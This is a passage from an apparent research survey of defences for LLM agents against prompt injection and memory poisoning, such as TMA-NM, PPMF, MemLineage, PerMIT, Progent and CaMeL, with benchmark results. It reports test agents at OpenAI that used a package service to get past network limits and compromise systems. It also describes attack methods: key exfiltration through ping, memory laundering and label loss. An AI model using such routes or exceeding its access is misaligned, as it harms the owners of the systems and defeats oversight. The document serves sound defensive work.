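Other methods look for influence after the agent has acted. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a program called NeuroTaint that reads the log of a finished run. It links each source to later tool calls, including calls in other sessions, and looks for three kinds of influence:

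- The source's content appears in the call, perhaps reworded.
- The source changed which call the agent made, although none of its content appears there.
- The source passed through memory and affected a later session.

NeuroTaint first compares the text of the source with the text of the call. If it finds no match, it asks a model whether the agent would still have made the call if the log had contained neutral text instead of the source.

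Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own. In half of them, an untrusted source was meant to affect a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of these cases, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. Fides found 54.0%, and 50.5% of its alarms were correct, but it tracks permitted paths between tools and is not designed to identify which text caused an action. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved content that rewording or storage in memory had made hard to recognise.

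When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 mini, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the cases. Cai and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the stronger model blocking some attacks itself, which left no harmful call to trace. This makes the 54.7% figure hard to interpret as a detection rate.

NeuroTaint could help the clerk find out which email led to a bad payment, but it runs too late to stop the payment. A gate with the same error rate would also be risky, because an attacker could keep trying until the gate missed an attack. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this problem by running the model again without the suspect text.

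### A gate on every consequential call

Accurate labels have no effect unless the harness checks them before each action. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, which means that no request may reach a protected resource without passing the check.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could contact unknown computers, but not before running "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside the address that ping looked up.

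A gate also has to cover indirect routes. The same paper discusses an incident at OpenAI in which test agents could not connect to the internet directly but could use a shared service for downloading software packages. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents made that service send requests for them and went on to compromise systems at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

The clerk's firm could make a similar mistake by checking every use of the payment tool but letting the agent edit supplier records freely. If a nightly payment run took its account numbers from those records, the agent could redirect the money without calling the payment tool.

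Hu and colleagues would have someone review every argument of every tool in advance. For example, a payee would need to come from a trusted source, while a payment reference might be safe to take from anywhere. The gate blocks any call that has an unreviewed argument. The main remaining risk, in their view, is that a reviewer wrongly marks an argument as safe. Reviewing tools at scale is still an open problem.

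### Origin, truth and authority

The gate has to decide what a text may cause, which is separate from who sent it and whether it is true. Alpay and Alpay prove that a signature cannot establish whether a statement is true. Their short proof compares two worlds with the same keys and the same signed statement, which is true in one world and false in the other. A program that checks only the signature receives the same input in both worlds, so it cannot be right in both.

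Knowing where a text came from does not determine how much authority it should have either. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this with coding agents that had to choose between two software packages. In each of 72 pairs, one publisher's description included a false statement about the rival package, such as that its development had stopped. The description contained no instruction, and the publisher posted it under its own name. The agent chose that publisher's package all 72 times.

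A valid digital signature on the package barely helped, and the attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 cases. In half the replies, the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Presenting every description as its publisher's own statement did not help at all. The agent said who had made the claim but still relied on it.

Across 13 other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, ranging from none for some models to nearly all for others. Each test ended when the agent called the installation tool, so no software was installed.

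The false claims were not commands, so perfectly separating instructions from data would not have stopped them. Similarly, the agent might still pay the new account if the supplier's email contained no request and only stated the new account number. Origin-bound authority therefore has to limit the effects of facts and values as well as instructions.

Louck and colleagues propose a check on standing, which is a speaker's right to make claims about a particular subject. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare that a rival's package is abandoned. Software can check standing against the registry's ownership records without determining whether the claim is true. Using the check to select which descriptions to alter stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices.

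However, checking standing would not protect the clerk. A supplier has the right to state its own bank details, so the check would accept the email even if a criminal had sent it from the supplier's mailbox. The firm would still have to treat such a statement only as a reason to ask a question.

### Raising authority without letting the attacker help

If labels could only fall, the new account number could never become trusted, even after the clerk's phone call. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) discusses the same difficulty in ordinary programs. The strictest rule, noninterference, forbids any flow of information that the labels do not allow. Even a password checker breaks it, because a stranger's guess affects whether the system grants access, and the reply reveals a little about the password.

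Practical systems therefore allow two kinds of exception. Declassification releases secret information, while endorsement treats information as more trustworthy than the sources that influenced it. Both are dangerous if an attacker can influence how the system uses them, and Cecchetti and colleagues set a condition on each.

Robust declassification protects releases of secrets. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) informally describes it as requiring that an attacker who interferes learn no more than one who only watches. For example, the clerk's agent may tell a supplier which of its invoices the firm has paid. If the supplier could use its email to control which records the agent disclosed, it might obtain a competitor's prices.

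Transparent endorsement allows the system to endorse a value only if the party who supplied it could already read it. In Cecchetti and colleagues' example of a sealed-bid auction, Alice sends the auctioneer a bid that Bob cannot read, but the system lets him build his own bid by adding one to hers. If the auctioneer endorses the result as Bob's, he wins every time without knowing what Alice offered.

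An agent could make the same mistake when checking a supplier's identity. Suppose the firm accepts new bank details from anyone who can state the amount of its last payment. The email leaves the amount out, and the agent fills it in from the firm's own ledger. The check then passes even though the sender has shown no knowledge of the payment.

Nonmalleable information flow combines both conditions. The name comes from cryptography, where an attacker can turn a malleable encrypted message into a related one without reading it. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that their small programming language enforces the conditions. Language models don't run in that language, so the proof can guide the design of a harness but doesn't cover the model's reasoning. Louck adapts the idea to agent memory with a looser version of transparent endorsement, in which only a party trusted on the matter may raise a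 text's authority, and untrusted text can never raise its own. This rule stops an email from gaining authority by claiming that it has been confirmed, but it does not by itself require that the sender could read what the agent attributes to them.

*PerMIT* (2026), another memory design, keeps each endorsement narrow. When a user confirms something, the harness creates a new trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted. If the clerk confirmed the supplier's account number by phone, the number would gain authority, but a request for faster payment in the same email would not. The design's guarantee assumes that any accepted confirmation reflects what the user intended. If the firm lets a model confirm changes on the clerk's behalf, the proof does not guarantee that the model will be right.

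## Do memory systems built on this principle work when tested?

Four research designs put a version of origin-bound authority between an agent's memory and its tools, and all four report no successful attacks in their main experiments. However, a gate that refuses every payment supported by outside text will block every attack in any test where the labels are correct, whatever the attacker writes. The results for legitimate actions, and for tests where the researchers deliberately broke an assumption, are therefore more informative.

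### Two confirmations or one approval

Louck calls the first design TMA-NM, short for Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable. When the agent saves a memory, a monitor outside the model records the channel the content came through and sets how the memory may be used. Content from the user or a trusted tool may drive an action, the agent's own notes may only inform one, and outside content may do neither. A note based on outside content is still labeled as outside content, however the agent words it. The output of a trusted tool also gets this label if the tool received outside content as input.

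The gate acts when the agent proposes something consequential, such as a payment, a change of settings or sending data out. Its algorithm is short:

1. Take the security-relevant value v from the tool call. For a payment, v is the payee's account.
2. Collect U, the retrieved untrusted memories that push for v.
3. If U is empty, allow the action.
4. Otherwise, collect C, the independent trusted parties that vouch for v.
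5. If C has at least two members, raise the authority of the memories in U and allow the action.
6. If the user has freshly approved this exact action, use up the approval and allow the action.
7. Otherwise, refuse.

In the supplier example, v is the new account number and U contains the March note. The firm's supplier register still lists the old account, so it does not confirm the new one. Even if the bank confirmed that the new account was in the supplier's name, C would have only one member, so the payment would need the clerk's approval. If the agent proposed the old account instead, no untrusted memory would support that number, and the payment would go through without the clerk's approval.

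The clerk's approval works only once and covers the tool, the payee and the amount, along with a random number and a timestamp, so it becomes void if the payee changes between approval and payment. Louck counts two trusted parties as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. A firm's internal register and a bank's confirmation service could qualify, but three emails from the same supplier could not, because outside content never counts as a trusted party.

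The monitor also logs every write, every increase in authority and every verdict. Each log entry includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one, so if an entry is later edited, it no longer matches the hash in the next entry. An auditor could use the log to find a mislabelled channel, but the log does not stop any action.

### What the theorems cover

Louck's formal argument starts with a definition. A defence D gives each memory x a label in the order

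untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted.

Let τ be any sequence of the three laundering routes: the agent's own summary, a trusted tool that repeats outside content, and planted items that seem to agree. The defence is malleable if, for some x and τ,

D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x).

Laundering can raise a memory's label without any trusted party's consent. The security property to prove is that a memory of untrusted origin cannot authorise a consequential action without k independent trusted confirmations or a fresh user approval.

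The three theorems concern a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and k = 2:

- A gate that decides from a memory's content, or from a derivation link that laundering can break, is malleable and can violate the security property. In the counterexample, the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- If the monitor does not fix a memory's origin when the agent writes it, the property fails.
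- With TMA-NM's gate, the property holds in all 3,270 states that the model can reach.

Louck established these results with a model checker, a program that works through every possible state. To extend the third result, Louck started the checker from every state that satisfies a chosen condition, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that each single step preserves the condition. Louck argued by hand that this covers any number of memories and sessions, and left a complete machine-checked proof for future work.

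The first theorem matters for gates that ignore origin but let useful actions through. It cannot apply to every gate that ignores origin, because one that refuses everything is perfectly safe. The second shows that TMA-NM needs labels fixed when a memory is written, but not that every design does. The third is close to true by definition, since the model permits an action only when the security property already holds for it. The checker did rule out an odd sequence of saves, rewrites and approvals that gets around the gate. It could not test whether a real harness labels an email correctly or recognises which memories influenced the choice of an account number.

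### Eight models and five rules

Louck built MEM-INV-Bench to compare defences across 12 areas of work, such as finance, payroll and healthcare. The main experiment used eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Louck tested each model against a direct attack and the three laundering routes, with 24 runs of each. The figures below are percentages.

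| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust scoring (judges a memory's content) | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Lineage (follows derivation links) | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Capability design (tracks data within one session) | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
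| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The last column covers legitimate actions that rely on outside information nobody has confirmed. A zero there means the agent has to ask the user, which is safer but takes the user's time.

A second experiment removed parts of TMA-NM one at a time. Against undefended agents, blatant attacks succeeded 44% of the time, disguised attacks 28%, and attacks by someone who knew the defence 22%. Without origin binding, the rates returned to exactly these figures. Without the route for confirming outside information, attacks still failed, but completion of useful tasks fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log affected neither attack success nor task completion.

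Louck also connected the monitor to Mem0, the memory system whose model rewrites text as short facts. The monitor kept its labels in a separate record, so the rewriting could not erase them. Across six models, attacks succeeded in half of 96 episodes without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. Both setups allowed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions. In a longer test, where agents looked things up over several steps before acting, the attack success rate fell from 61.7% to zero.

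Four published memory attacks, including the dormant email attack from Das and colleagues' Trojan Hippo Bench, gave the same result when rebuilt to run in the same software. Undefended agents carried out 38.2% of the attacks overall, while agents with TMA-NM carried out none in 1,152 runs.

In one experiment, the attacker controlled some of the trusted parties and made them vouch for the malicious value. The attack never succeeded with one compromised party, because the gate required two confirmations. With two independent compromised parties, it succeeded 67% of the time, and requiring three confirmations brought the rate back to zero. The gate assumes that the confirming parties are independent. When the two compromised parties belonged to the same administrative domain, attacks succeeded 67% of the time if the monitor only counted confirmations, and never if it also checked the parties'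 domains.

### Where the rivals' scores come from

Louck represented each kind of defence with a fixed rule instead of running the rival systems, and simple arithmetic reproduces the resulting scores. Undefended agents acted on 74% of the attacks that used the agent's own summary, 68% of those that used a trusted tool and 61% of those that used planted agreement, an average of 68%.

The trust-scoring rule accepts every laundered memory, so it also scores 68%. The capability rule assumes that stored memory is clean, so it matches the undefended agent in every column. The lineage rule accepts the first two routes and blocks the third, which gives

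(74 + 68 + 0) / 3 ≈ 47.

The models determined how often an agent tried to carry out an attack, and a rule written in advance determined whether each attempt succeeded. The scores therefore show what follows from Louck's description of each class, and do not measure Fides or CaMeL, two systems that inspired the capability rule. TMA-NM's zero arises the same way and also depends on the test having assigned the labels correctly.

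Louck replies that each rival was tested under its most favourable assumptions, with no errors in extracting links for the lineage rule and a clean memory store for the capability rule. The second assumption does little to help the capability rule, because the attack consists of putting something bad into the store. However, Ahad and colleagues found independent evidence of the underlying weakness. In their tests, Fides's integrity label was usually missing when a later session retrieved a planted document.

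Louck also tested whether tuning the gate would help. A model scored each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the gate blocked it. Attacks stopped completely only when the gate blocked everything. A setting that allowed all legitimate actions also let through 25.9% of laundered attacks. A middle setting cut attacks to 3.7% but allowed only a third of legitimate actions. The test used real model judgments, but only three models, 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

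Louck also tried a stricter lineage rule that refuses any action whose derivation record is inconclusive. This cut the success rate of attacks through the agent's own summary from 78% to zero, but it blocked every legitimate action with an inconclusive record and still let through 74% of attacks that used a trusted tool. Louck adds that a lineage system could close this gap by carrying labels of origin, but would then be a version of TMA-NM. That may be right, but it limits the theorem to lineage systems without such labels.

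The strongest reply is that TMA-NM remained useful, since it reached zero while still allowing all the legitimate actions that had enough confirmation. Step 2 of the algorithm is the harder practical problem. In one of the supporting studies, the monitor matched text to find the memories that supported a value, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could disguise the value to avoid a match. A model might also assemble an account number from fragments in several notes.

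The gate does not cover ordinary answers either. If the clerk asked for the supplier's account number, the agent could give the criminal's number, with a note of its source. The clerk could then type that number into the bank's website, and the payment would not pass through the gate.

### Matching an action's risk to its support

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* describes the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF). Its gate compares the risk of the proposed action with the supporting memory's rank on the six-step scale from unknown to system.

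| Type of action | Examples | Lowest rank that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching, opening a page | External |
| Navigating | Resuming a saved workflow | User history |
| Causing an outside effect | Sending an email, deleting a file | User confirmed |
| Purchasing | Paying, booking | User confirmed |
| Changing credentials | Updating a password | User confirmed |

PPMF is stricter than TMA-NM about the source of the payee. TMA-NM lets a trusted tool supply it, while PPMF ranks a trusted tool below the level a payment needs. Even the supplier's old account would need a recorded confirmation, perhaps from the day the clerk first set up the supplier.

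When several memories match the details of a tool call, the gate bases its decision on the least trusted one. When the match is partial or missing, it considers every retrieved memory. A confirmed note about one supplier therefore cannot authorize a tool call involving another supplier's account.

When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the notes, attacks on undefended agents succeeded in 93.3% of 30 synthetic cases and 49.0% of 96 cases based on AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks in banking, travel and office work. PPMF stopped all of these attacks and allowed every confirmed legitimate action. In a larger test, none of 629 attacks adapted from logs of earlier AgentDojo runs succeeded, so the 95% upper limit on the true success rate of such attacks is about 0.5%.

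Notes can be unsafe even when few attacks succeed. When the smaller Qwen2.5-3B wrote the notes, only 8.3% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but 99.0% of the notes presented outside content as the user's own history, a workflow or a confirmation. A different agent could still act on those notes, as could the same agent if the request were worded differently.

The researchers also built a small web server where an attack counted as successful only if it changed something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. All 20 attacks worked on the undefended agent. A filter that looked for risky words let 30% of them through and blocked all five legitimate tasks. PPMF blocked the attacks and allowed the legitimate tasks.

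They then damaged the records that the gate relies on. The table shows the results, in percentages, for missing source records and forged confirmations, which were given earlier, and for three other faults.

| Fault in the records | Attacks that succeeded | Confirmed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of source records missing | 0 | 81.4 |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0 | 78.4 |
| 10% of outside sources labelled as user history | 0 | 100 |
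| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8 | 100 |
| 10% of risky actions labelled as reading | 11.2 | 100 |

Missing confirmations, like missing source records, made the agent less useful but not less safe. The wrong "user history" labels did no harm because the risky actions in the test needed the higher "user confirmed" rank. When confirmations were forged or risk labels were wrong, the share of attacks that got through was about the same as the share of records that were wrong, because the gate has no second check to catch such errors.

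The gate also refuses a legitimate payment if the harness fails to retrieve the memory that records the clerk's confirmation. With 20 distracting memories in the store, PPMF allowed 79.4% of confirmed actions when the agent retrieved ten memories and 99.0% when it retrieved 20.

The researchers compared PPMF with simple filters and with partial versions of PPMF. They did not run CaMeL, Fides or Progent, which also control tool calls, so the results do not show that PPMF is better than those systems.

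### What a signature proves

Some designs sign prompts or memories cryptographically. The writer uses a private key to compute a signature from the text, and the harness checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the text has not changed since someone with the private key signed it. It does not show who first thought of the words, whether they are true or what they may cause.

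If the clerk's computer signs each request, the harness can reject an email made to look like one. This is useful because models often judge who is speaking by style. But a signed request to "pay whatever is due" does not specify an account. If the clerk pastes the supplier's email into a request, the signature covers the supplier's words too.

The signature also has no further effect once the harness has checked it and put the request into the prompt, in the same sequence as everything else the model reads. To limit an action, the harness has to keep the result of the check and pass it to the gate.

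*MemLineage* tests the limits of signing memories. Each registered writer, such as the user or the agent, has its own key. The harness signs every entry and adds it to a log where any rewriting can be detected. Deleting an entry leaves a marker, so the deletion stays visible.

The researchers tested a signature-only version against three scripted attacks. It blocked entries from a writer with no registered key. It accepted a poisoned record that reached memory through a legitimate route and a memory the agent had written after reading an outside document, because both carried the agent's genuine signature.

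In a two-session version of the third attack, the agent summarised an outside supplier's document and stored the summary under the user's key. The next session loaded only the summary, which had a valid user signature, and the agent sent a sensitive email because of it. Sharma's signed memories have a similar gap.

Signatures are more useful for protecting labels. In this design, the signature covers both the text and its trust label, so someone who broke into the memory database could not change "external" to "trusted" without invalidating the signature.

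### Labels that fade along a chain

The full *MemLineage* design links each new memory to the memories that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each link from a parent p to a new memory c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced it. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number is worse. The new memory's level is

trust(c) = max { 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p) : p is a parent of c },

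where τ is a threshold and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The memory takes the worst level among the parents whose influence exceeds the threshold. The researchers prove that an untrusted label survives any chain of rewrites in which every link exceeds τ.

The simplest setting gives every parent a weight of 1, so the label never fades. A more selective setting asks a second model to estimate each weight. Suppose its estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite. The fifth link then has a weight of

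0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22.

With τ = 0.3, this link no longer counts. If no other link exceeds the threshold, the formula has nothing to take a maximum over, and the design treats the memory as trusted. An attacker could cause the same failure by getting the second model to assign low weights. An agent that saved a note without recording its parents would cause it by accident.

The researchers tested three versions of this weakness, and the sensitive action went ahead in all three. Stricter settings stopped it each time. One of these settings blocked sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent, but it also blocked a reminder that the user had saved directly.

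This default is also the basis for Louck's lineage rule, in which laundering removes the link and the memory becomes trusted. But the main tests of the original design gave every parent a weight of 1. With that setting, an ordinary summary keeps its link as long as the harness records what the model had retrieved. Louck's 47% therefore applies to the design when a link to a parent is lost, not to its usual behaviour.

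In those main tests, the full design stopped all three scripted attacks. Each attack was a fixed script with one fixed outcome, so a reported rate of zero means only that the script failed. Tests with live models were small. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in none of 20 with it. That second result is compatible with a true rate of up to 16% with the defence.

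Without a defence, the attack succeeded in one of six banking cases from AgentDojo. After the researchers told the agent to trust workflow records in tool output, the attack succeeded in all six cases without the defence and in none with it.

Blocking an attack does not finish the user's task. In the second banking test, an agent that could only block bad payments completed two of the six tasks. It completed four after the researchers added a repair option, which replaces an untrusted payee or amount with a value from a trusted source and leaves the rest of the call unchanged.

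In the supplier case, repair would send the £8,000 to the account on file. This would keep the money from the criminal, but the payment would be wrong if the honest supplier had closed that account. The trusted replacement values in the banking tests came from the benchmark's own answers, whereas a real firm would have to supply and label them itself.

Checking individual arguments still has a clear advantage over blocking whole sessions. In a test of 13 legitimate actions where trusted and untrusted text appeared together, a rule that blocked any action with untrusted text in context allowed none. Checking individual arguments allowed nine, either by accepting trusted values or by repairing untrusted ones, and let no attacker's value through.

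### Keeping untrusted memory out of sight

*PerMIT* hides untrusted memories from the model that plans and calls tools. A second model, which has no tools, searches them and returns a handle, a placeholder such as "item 3". The planning model can pass the handle to a tool without seeing what it stands for. The other three designs can let a model read untrusted memories and then limit what that model does.

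When a handle reaches a sensitive tool, a confirmation gate shows the exact text it refers to, the text's source and the user's task. A user or a checking model then accepts or rejects it. All tool output starts as untrusted, and so does anything the user pastes, which covers a case that signed prompts miss.

The researchers proved two guarantees and checked the proofs for a single user's memory with Lean 4, a proof-checking program. One guarantee is that every argument of a sensitive tool call is either something the user typed or something the user approved for that tool, down to the exact characters.

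The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting point, user input, random choices and schedule but different untrusted memories. If D(ρ) is everything the interface displayed together with the decisions made on it, and B(ρ) is the planning model's behaviour, then

D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⟹ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

Hidden memories can affect the agent only by changing what the interface displays or what the user or checking model decides. This limit covers the agent's answers as well as its actions, unlike TMA-NM's guarantee. It offers no protection if the clerk approves the criminal's account.

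The researchers tested the design on Trojan Hippo Bench with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Attacks succeeded 0–10% of the time even when the gate approved everything. With perfect decisions, or with any of three checking models, no attacks succeeded. The benchmark has 20 attack cases per configuration, so 10% is two cases. The checking models therefore had very few attacks left to catch, and their zero rates are weak evidence of how well they would judge a convincing email.

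When every decision was correct, the agents scored 89–97% on average across seven kinds of ordinary task. When models did the checking, the agents scored 71–93%, and the models wrongly rejected 8–32% of legitimate requests.

An approval in this design also stays in force whenever the agent uses the same exact value with the same tool, even if the task, the amount or the other arguments change. If the clerk approved the new account for the payment tool, the agent could pay later invoices to it without asking again. TMA-NM would need a new approval each time unless two trusted parties had confirmed the account.

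A second part of the design lets many users share memories. An item becomes available without further checks after enough users endorse it. A rejection pauses this process and sends the item to a panel of up to 31 later users, where 20 acceptances clear it and 12 rejections remove it.

In the researchers' main example, honest reviewers catch a poisoned item 60% of the time, ten endorsements are enough and two of them can come from attackers. The chance that all eight honest endorsers miss the poison is

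0.4⁸ ≈ 0.07%.

The panel adds about 0.83%, for a total of roughly 0.9% per attempt. Requiring more endorsements would barely help, because most of the risk comes from the panel. In simulations, the risk also rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

In live tests with up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted attacks reached the shared memory. However, the agents in each community all used models from one family, so they might well have shared weaknesses. This kind of endorsement also works poorly for a supplier's bank details, since most users could not check them.

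While testing other defences, the same researchers found a real labelling error in the published code for Das and colleagues' rule, which blocks sending after contact with outside text and is backed by a proof. The tool for searching emails marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program but not in the part that the sending tool checked. With the model GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded against each of two memory designs. The proof was not wrong, but the program did not do what the proof assumed. The logs do not establish that poisoned memories triggered the four emails sent in the successful attacks.

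### What the tests leave out

No standard benchmark had a realistic mix of tasks for testing these designs, so each team wrote or adapted its own test cases. *MemLineage* checked all 97 user tasks in the AgentDojo release it used and found none that carried memory from one session to another.

It is hard to say from these tests how often an ordinary user would have to step in. In one PPMF test, 50 of 250 legitimate tasks needed an extra confirmation because the researchers had designed exactly 50 to need one. TMA-NM's perfect score for legitimate actions covers cases where the test had already supplied the confirmations.

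The label errors were also artificial, because the PPMF tests corrupted records at random and real errors are likely to cluster. For example, a memory system that wrongly trusted the firm's accounting software would mislabel every account number that the agent had copied there from an email. The missed update in the email search tool could likewise happen every time the agent used that tool.

Nobody has measured how often two independent confirmations exist. Louck says this depends on the deployment and leaves it to future work. In a test with one to four available confirmations, TMA-NM allowed an action exactly when there were enough to meet the gate's requirement, but the test provided those confirmations.

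A new bank account is a difficult case because the firm's register can't confirm the account until someone updates the register. If someone updates it from the supplier's email, the confirmation comes from the same email that the gate is meant to check. Louck's definition of independence rules this out, but the monitor compares only the two parties' administrative domains. The register and the bank belong to different domains, so the monitor would count both as independent.

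Many real changes of bank details would therefore depend on the clerk's approval. A single-use approval proves that the clerk agreed to pay £8,000 to that account, but not that the clerk phoned the supplier first. None of the four studies measured how well people make this decision, or how carefully they read a request after approving dozens of others.

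## Can limiting an agent's tools do the same job?

TMA-NM and PPMF check where a payee's account number came from. Many other designs use a simpler check of whether the user's task needs the proposed action. For example, while an agent is only summarising emails, the harness can switch off the payment tool so no email can cause a payment. This works well when an attacker wants something the task does not involve. But in the supplier case, the clerk has asked for the payment, and the criminal wants it sent to a different account.

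### The task's limits and the source's limits

Let T(q) be the set of tool calls that the harness allows for a user's request q. Under a task limit, a call c may run if

c ∈ T(q),

regardless of whose text led to it. Under a source limit, the effect of text from origin o must stay within A(o), regardless of the task.

The clerk's request to "pay whatever is due" doesn't specify a supplier, amount or account, so T(q) has to contain payments that the harness cannot list in advance. If it contains payments to any account, the £8,000 payment to the criminal passes the check. Removing every tool except the payment tool would not help, because the March note would still determine the payee.

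The firm could limit T(q) to accounts in its supplier register. That would stop the payment, but only because the firm has decided that payees may come from the register but not from an email. This is already a rule about sources, though it covers only one argument of one tool.

Most requests leave something open. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks in AgentDojo by how much the user had specified. Some requests name the action and every detail, others name the action but leave details such as the payee to a file or message, and the most open tell the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases with the most open requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. The clerk's request names the action but not the payee, so a task limit does little to control who gets paid.

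### Rules for tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) turns a task limit into explicit rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as allowing emails only to Alice. Before each call, ordinary software compares the tool's name and arguments with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. If T(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the harness applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

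T(P′) ⊆ T(P).

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, makes this comparison. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval from a person or a predefined rule, so the agent's permissions can only shrink, not grow, without approval.

With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% with the first policy alone and zero with a careful human reviewer. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval. When Ma and colleagues had an attacking model adapt its texts to the defended agent, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent and 52.4% with no defence.

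The supplier's note could make the automatic narrowing work against the clerk. The first policy for "pay whatever is due" would have to leave the account unspecified. After the agent recalls the note, the model that maintains the policy might propose allowing payments only to the new account. Because that policy is narrower, the harness would apply it without asking anyone, and the agent could then pay only the criminal's account.

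Shi and colleagues use the same mechanism in a harmless example. The agent looks up the user's name on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the harness then restricts messages to that name. This is safe if the lookup is reliable, but the solver checks only whether the new policy is narrower, not where the name came from. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write.

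### A plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), limits the agent's actions and also follows the data that the actions use. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call and how data passes between them.
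2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a detail from untrusted text, a second model reads that text. This quarantined model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

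CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, but they are closer to the integrity labels described earlier than to the permissions that Hardy wanted to give the compiler. A tag describes a value's history and does not by itself authorize any action.

Writing the program first prevents an email from adding an action, because the planning model is never given the email. The tags are meant to stop an email from changing the details of an action already in the program. In the supplier case, the program might find the unpaid invoices, have the quarantined model look up each supplier's account number, and pay. If the number came from the March email, its tag would record that. A policy that requires a trusted payee would then block the payment, so CaMeL would be enforcing a source limit for this one value.

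*The LLMbda Calculus* measured the two kinds of protection separately by rerunning CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The benchmark pairs each of 16 tasks with nine attacks, for 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the program could contain everything the attack needs, as it does in the supplier case.

| Model | Policy checks | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted in completed runs |
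|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

Writing the program first stopped nearly all these attacks. Adding the policy checks stopped the rest, but the agent then failed almost half of the tasks it had been completing. In another team's test, CaMeL with policies on completed only 7 of 21 Slack tasks. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of ten defences, CaMeL was the most effective overall but lost the most utility on four of the five models.

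Some of this loss is unavoidable. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, so the payee has to come from untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* tests an agent, Randori, that handles these tasks by letting the planning model endorse chosen values before the agent reads them. Randori completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the attacker had replaced the contents of the payment file, and the agent made the payment described in the new text.

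The CaMeL paper places this case outside its threat model. A label shows only that the payee came from the file. Whether the payment is proper depends on whether the clerk meant to let the file's author choose the payee and whether the attacker had any right to edit the file. A system that enforces origin-bound authority needs to know both, but it can't learn either from the request "pay the bill in this file".

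The planning model can also undo the separation by accident. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the tests without policy checks, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could again determine the agent's actions. An attack succeeded even though the planning model never read the attacker's text.

The tags can also go missing. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that inserting an untrusted value into longer text made the result count as trusted. A payment instruction built around the supplier's account number could lose its tag this way. Secrets can also escape through a line of code that does not run. Suppose a program sets a flag to "not rich" only when an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, and the flag's unchanged value reveals the high balance, but CaMeL has not marked the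 flag as secret.

### Hiding untrusted text from the model that acts

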